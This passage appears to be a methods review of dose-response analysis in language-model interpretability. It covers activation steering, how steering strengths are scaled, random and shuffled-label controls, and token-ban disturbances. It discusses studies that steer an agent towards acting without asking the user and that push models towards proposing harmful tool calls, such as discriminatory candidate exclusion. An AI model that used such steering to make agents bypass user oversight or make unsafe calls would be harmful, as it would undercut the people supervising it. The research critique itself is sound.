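The same test applies to Kaplanski's dip. At the four highest doses, with 100 runs each, 41%, 51%, 32% and 41% of runs jumped to the new cluster and stayed there. This gives a χ² of 7.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, just below the cutoff of 7.8. The paper's interval for the dip excludes zero, but it comes from a comparison chosen after the dip appeared. About 140 new, independent runs at each of 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would be enough to detect a true dip of 14 points four times out of five.

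## Stronger steering of a model's internal activations

The injected text in the previous section changed what the model read. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while the prompt stays the same. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. To steer the model, an experimenter adds a second list, the steering vector, at one layer:

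h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. To find a vector for a trait such as caution, researchers commonly run the model on cautious and reckless texts, then subtract the average activations on the reckless texts from the average on the cautious ones.

Steering allows much finer doses than tools or instructions do. Its strength can take any value, including negative values that push the activations in the opposite direction, and differences in wording or prompt length can't explain the response. Steering requires access to the activations, so outside researchers mostly use it on open-weight models.

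### What a given strength means

The same α can be a mild dose in one layer and a severe one in another. An activation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose this length is typically 10 in an early layer and 100 in a late one. An added vector of length 2 is then 20% as long as a typical activation in the early layer and 2% as long in the late one.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) scale each steering vector to length 1 and divide the steering coefficient α by the average length of the activations at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents. This ratio, which they call ρ, makes doses more comparable between models. Within a model, however, they choose the best layer by the response per unit of α, because activations get longer in deeper layers and choosing by the response per unit of ρ would automatically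 favour those layers.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead express steering strength as a multiple of the activations' natural spread along a reference direction.

Neither unit accounts for how strongly the later layers respond to a particular direction. The effect also depends on which tokens the experimenter steers. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, a vector meant to make an agent more autonomous raised the average number of actions the agent took without asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per run. Applying the vector at the same strength only while the model read the prompt gave an average of 1.16, and applying it only while the model wrote gave 0.32.

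### Three patterns in one model

That study, from March 2026, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, towards five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The agent could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user, and it attempted each of 50 scenarios once per condition. The table shows the average number of actions other than asking the user, with the share of runs with no tool calls in brackets.

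| Strength | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0 (100%) |
| 5 | 0 (100%) | not tested | not tested |
| 10 | 0 (100%) | not tested | not tested |

The paper describes three patterns as steering gets stronger. With the autonomy and deference vectors, activity rises and then collapses. With the tool-use vector, the case mentioned in the first section, activity falls at medium strengths, and then a new stable behaviour appears in which 88% of the tool calls are web searches. The persistence and risk vectors only suppress behaviour.

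The evidence for the second pattern is mixed. The fall in tool use appears in the number of runs without a tool call, which rose from 19 to 29 out of 50, but the average number of actions rose at every step. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one between 19 and 29 about 4% of the time, and the study tested 35 steered conditions. The later drop from 29 to 13 is much clearer.

The data also don't support calling the new behaviour stable, because it appeared only at the highest strength tested. A few runs may have produced much of it. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 13 actions between runs at strength 3. With a total of 200 actions in 50 runs, this is possible only if at least one run had more than 40. Testing strengths such as 2.5, 3.5 and 4, with several runs per scenario, would show whether the behaviour persists over a range of strengths.

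Neither a vector's length nor the accuracy of its probe predicted the pattern. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a trait from the activations. The tool-use and risk vectors are the clearest comparison because they act at the same layer and have similar lengths (23.8 and 22.5). Their probes explained 79% and 80% of the variation in the trait labels, yet only the tool-use vector led to new actions. A vector can therefore predict a behaviour without causing it. However, five vectors are too few to establish that length and accuracy are never predictive.

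The vectors' names also don't reliably describe their effects. The deference vector made the model ask the user less often, perhaps because a deferential assistant carries out requests without questioning them. The study counts a run as autonomous whenever the agent doesn't ask the user, even if the agent does nothing, so the broken model at strength 10 gets a perfect autonomy score. The persistence and risk vectors got the highest autonomy scores, although they mostly suppressed behaviour. This weakens the paper's conclusion that all five vectors affect a single tendency to act independently.

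### Nearly straight lines in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues found much simpler curves. They steered 14 models towards five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) at seven doses from ρ = −0.20 to 0.20, and measured how the models rated statements in a moral questionnaire. A straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the ratings (R² ≥ 0.90) for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, so they summarise each curve by its slope. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the slope was 0.239 rating points per unit of α for care and 0.041 for authority.

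The narrow range may explain part of the contrast with the 35-billion-parameter model, because a short enough section of any smooth curve looks straight. Yu and colleagues stopped at 0.20 to preserve the models' general abilities, while the autonomy sweep continued past the point of collapse.

It is unclear how much further the agent study went, because it gives the tool-use push at strength 3 as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the activations without defining that term. If the term means the length of the whole list, ρ would be about 12.8, and the two studies tested completely different ranges. If it means the typical size of a single number, the list's length is √2048 ≈ 45 times that size, so ρ would be about 0.28, only slightly beyond the moral study's limit.

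Because of the filter for linear cases, the result also shows only that a suitable layer nearly always exists, which doesn't mean steering is usually linear. For each combination, Yu and colleagues picked the layer with the steepest slope among those that met the R² threshold. If only 10% of layers gave a nearly straight, rising response, and a model had 30 layers that behaved independently, the chance of finding at least one such layer would be 1 − 0.9^30 = 96%, about the same as 68 out of 70. This is only an illustration, because neighbouring layers aren't independent.

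An R² of 0.90 also allows considerable curvature. Suppose the rating rises by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 points at ρ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and falls by the same amounts at the negative doses. The slope between 0.10 and 0.20 is only a quarter of the slope between 0 and 0.10, yet a straight line fitted to these points still has an R² of 0.95.

The endpoints also differ. Yu and colleagues calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model assigns to each option, so their measure can change smoothly while the most probable answer stays the same. In an agent, a small shift can change an early choice and, with it, the course of the whole run, as in the Django example.

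These explanations could all be partly right. Researchers could test whether both studies follow the same curve, straight near zero and bending at larger doses, by increasing the dose in the moral study until the ratings break down and adding small doses to the agent study.

### Telling a specific effect from damage

A large enough push in almost any direction will damage a model, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the vector carries the intended meaning. A random vector of the same length can serve as a control. If it changes behaviour as much as the real vector does, the size of the push is enough to explain the effect. The 35-billion-parameter study reports no such control, so the suppression from its persistence and risk vectors may be due only to damage to the model.

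Bonás and colleagues did use placebo directions in their October 2026 study of unsafe tool calls. They gave models harmful requests, such as excluding job candidates from poor neighbourhoods, and counted the responses that proposed a harmful call, even if the text refused. They derived directions from the activations that preceded responses with many such calls and responses with few. Positive strengths push a model towards unsafe calls, and negative strengths push it away from them. The researchers tested three smaller models and transferred the directions to three larger relatives.

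In the larger models, random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, the direction carried over from the smaller model raised the rate by 27.5 points, so the size of the change to the activations can't alone explain the increase. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which no longer matched the behaviour on each prompt, raised the rate by 46.5 points.

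Shuffled labels are a harder control than random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters, while one built from real activations with shuffled labels lies where the model's states vary. The result for shuffled labels suggests that an effect of this size doesn't require a direction specific to harmful behaviour. A single shuffle can produce a powerful direction by luck, though, so experimenters should run many. A real direction that is no better than the shuffled ones has a one-in-four chance of beating 3 of them, and a one-in-20 chance of beating 19.

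The effect may be a general tendency to call tools. When Bonás and colleagues replaced the labels for unsafe calls with labels for any tool call, they got almost the same directions in all three smaller models (cosines of 0.995 or more, where 1 means identical). They caution that both sets of directions came from the same harmful requests, so the overlap may not extend to ordinary tasks.

### Unrelated tasks and limits on lost ability

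Experimenters can also measure a dose-response curve for performance on unrelated tasks. A vector that is specific to the target behaviour should change it at doses that leave the other tasks nearly unaffected. Yu and colleagues tested the general knowledge of 11 of their models with 2,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by at most 2.25 points for |ρ| up to 0.20, and by up to 5.2 points at 0.40.

This check can miss damage. Yu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model that could no longer write a coherent sentence might still score well. One of the 11 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26.45% before any steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It had almost no accuracy to lose, so its stable score is no evidence that steering left it undamaged.

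Bonás and colleagues set limits on side effects before choosing a steering strength. They allowed a strength only if it reduced accuracy on legitimate tool-calling tasks by no more than five points and made malformed, truncated, unreadable and repetitive outputs each no more than five points more common. Of the strengths that met these limits, they chose the smallest whose effect was within one standard error of the best. This avoids stronger steering when the extra benefit could be noise.

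The accuracy check used only 86 tasks. A steering strength that gave each task an 8% chance of turning from success to failure would still pass the check about one time in six. A final test on 914 other tasks was more reassuring, as the largest loss was 2.84 points. However, all of these tasks require a tool call, so a model that called tools too often could still do well on them. The limits should also cover tasks where the model should not call a tool.

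### A dose at the edge and a baseline of zero

Bonás and colleagues tested strengths from 0.25 to 8 in each direction. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rule selected +8, the highest, which raised unsafe calls from 0 to 76.5% in the final test. Since they tested no larger dose, this result shows neither the maximum effect nor the best strength. The experimenter should extend the range until the effect levels off or the next dose would exceed a limit on side effects.

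The models are also hard to compare because the selected strengths differed. For Ministral-3-8B, the limits allowed a strength of only +1, and unsafe calls rose from 2.9% to 9.2%. Qwen's larger increase came at eight times that nominal strength, so it doesn't show that Qwen is easier to steer at a given strength.

In the other direction, none of the two Qwen models' 340 unsteered responses in the tuning set contained an eligible call, meaning one that would change something. No negative strength could suppress these calls any further, so the rule set the strength to zero. In the final test, which used other scenarios, 2.4% of responses from the smaller Qwen model and 1% from the larger were unsafe. The published change of 0.00 points reuses those baseline responses, so it isn't evidence that suppression fails. To test suppression, the researchers would need scenarios in which these models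 misbehave often enough for a reduction to be visible.

Where there were unsafe calls to suppress, the measured effect of steering depended on which language model judged the calls. In Llama-3.1-70B, negative steering reduced unsafe calls by between 12 and 39 points, depending on the judge. Two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the calls they assessed.

### Whether a real mechanism must show a plateau

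*Criterion E2* in Mechanistic Validity requires the effect to plateau, in addition to requiring the seven strengths discussed in the first section. The rationale is that the effect of a genuine intervention levels off once it has saturated a specific computation, whereas general disruption keeps making every measure worse.

Damage to the model also plateaus, because a success rate can't fall below zero. The autonomy vector gave exactly the same result at strengths 5 and 10, where the model no longer made any tool calls. A plateau is therefore informative only if the model still performs well on other tasks.

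A real effect can also fail to plateau within the range an experimenter can test. The moral ratings were still changing at ρ = 0.20, and a larger push might have damaged the models before saturating any specific computation. When the intervention removes a component of the model, the dose can't exceed complete removal, and the effect may still be growing at that point. Mechanistic Validity defines a strength of 1 as full removal, yet its formal version of the criterion also requires a plateau and calls for only five strengths.

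Damage to the model can also hide a plateau in the effect of steering. With the autonomy vector, the average number of actions fell from 2.10 to 1.92 between strengths 2 and 3. Dividing the average at each strength by the share of runs with at least one tool call gives 0.5, 1.1, 3.0 and 3.0 actions at strengths 0 to 3. The vector's specific effect may therefore have levelled off while more runs failed altogether. This is only weak evidence, because steering affects which runs make a call, and many unsteered runs make no calls even though nothing is wrong with them.

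The more useful part of the criterion is the requirement to measure both target and unrelated behaviour at every strength. *Mechanistic Validity* has a separate selectivity criterion, which requires the effect on the target task to exceed the effect on others. This distinguishes a mechanism from damage more directly than the shape of one curve does. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* also combines dose-response analysis with controls, and adds predictions registered before the test data exist.

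### Measuring the disturbance itself

The same well-defined setting can disturb two models by different amounts. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) show this in *Decoding-Level Taboo* by intervening on the model's choice of tokens instead of its activations. Whenever the model's most probable next token would start a new word, their software bans the i most probable tokens and picks the next most probable one. The nominal dose is i, which they set to 1, 2, 4 or 8.

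They measure the disturbance by how much less probable the replacement is than the preferred token:

ΔS = log2(P_preferred / P_replacement)

The unit is bits, and each bit is a factor of two in probability. In an invented example, a confident model gives its first choice a probability of 90% and its second 5%, while a less confident model gives them 40% and 30%. At i = 1, the ban amounts to log2(90/5) = 4.2 bits for the confident model and log2(40/30) = 0.4 bits for the other, so the same setting is about ten times as strong for the confident model.

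This difference matters when comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions, which are often more confident. The table shows how many school mathematics problems each model still solved at i = 1, out of those it normally solves.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Bits per ban in the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | more than in the base version |
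| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | more |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | more |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | no more |

In the first three families, the tuned versions did better at i = 1 even though they received a larger disturbance, measured in bits, so a weaker disturbance can't explain their advantage. The gap would probably be even wider at an equal number of bits.

Kamijo and colleagues average the bits over the text that each model writes under the ban, so the measured dose depends partly on the response. Some failing runs repeated the same fragment until they hit the token limit. In such a loop, a model often gives the next token a very high probability, so every further ban adds many bits to the average. Bans also made answers about 1.4 times as long at i = 1, which means more bans per answer. Measuring the bits on the same fixed texts for every model would avoid both problems.

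The effect of a disturbance depends on where it occurs as well as its size in bits. When Kamijo and colleagues banned tokens in the middle of words, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell to 1%, but it stayed at 81% under a much larger disturbance at the starts of words. The task's format can also affect the curve. On multiple-choice questions, the ban can rule out the answer letter and force an arbitrary new choice, so accuracy sometimes rose again at larger i. Kamijo and colleagues rightly treat this rise as an artefact of the format.

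Steering studies could convert their doses in a similar way, by measuring how much each vector changes the next-token probabilities on a fixed set of neutral texts. Plotting behaviour against that change, as well as against α or ρ, would show whether a model that seems hard to steer behaves much the same despite large changes in these probabilities, or whether the vector barely changed them.
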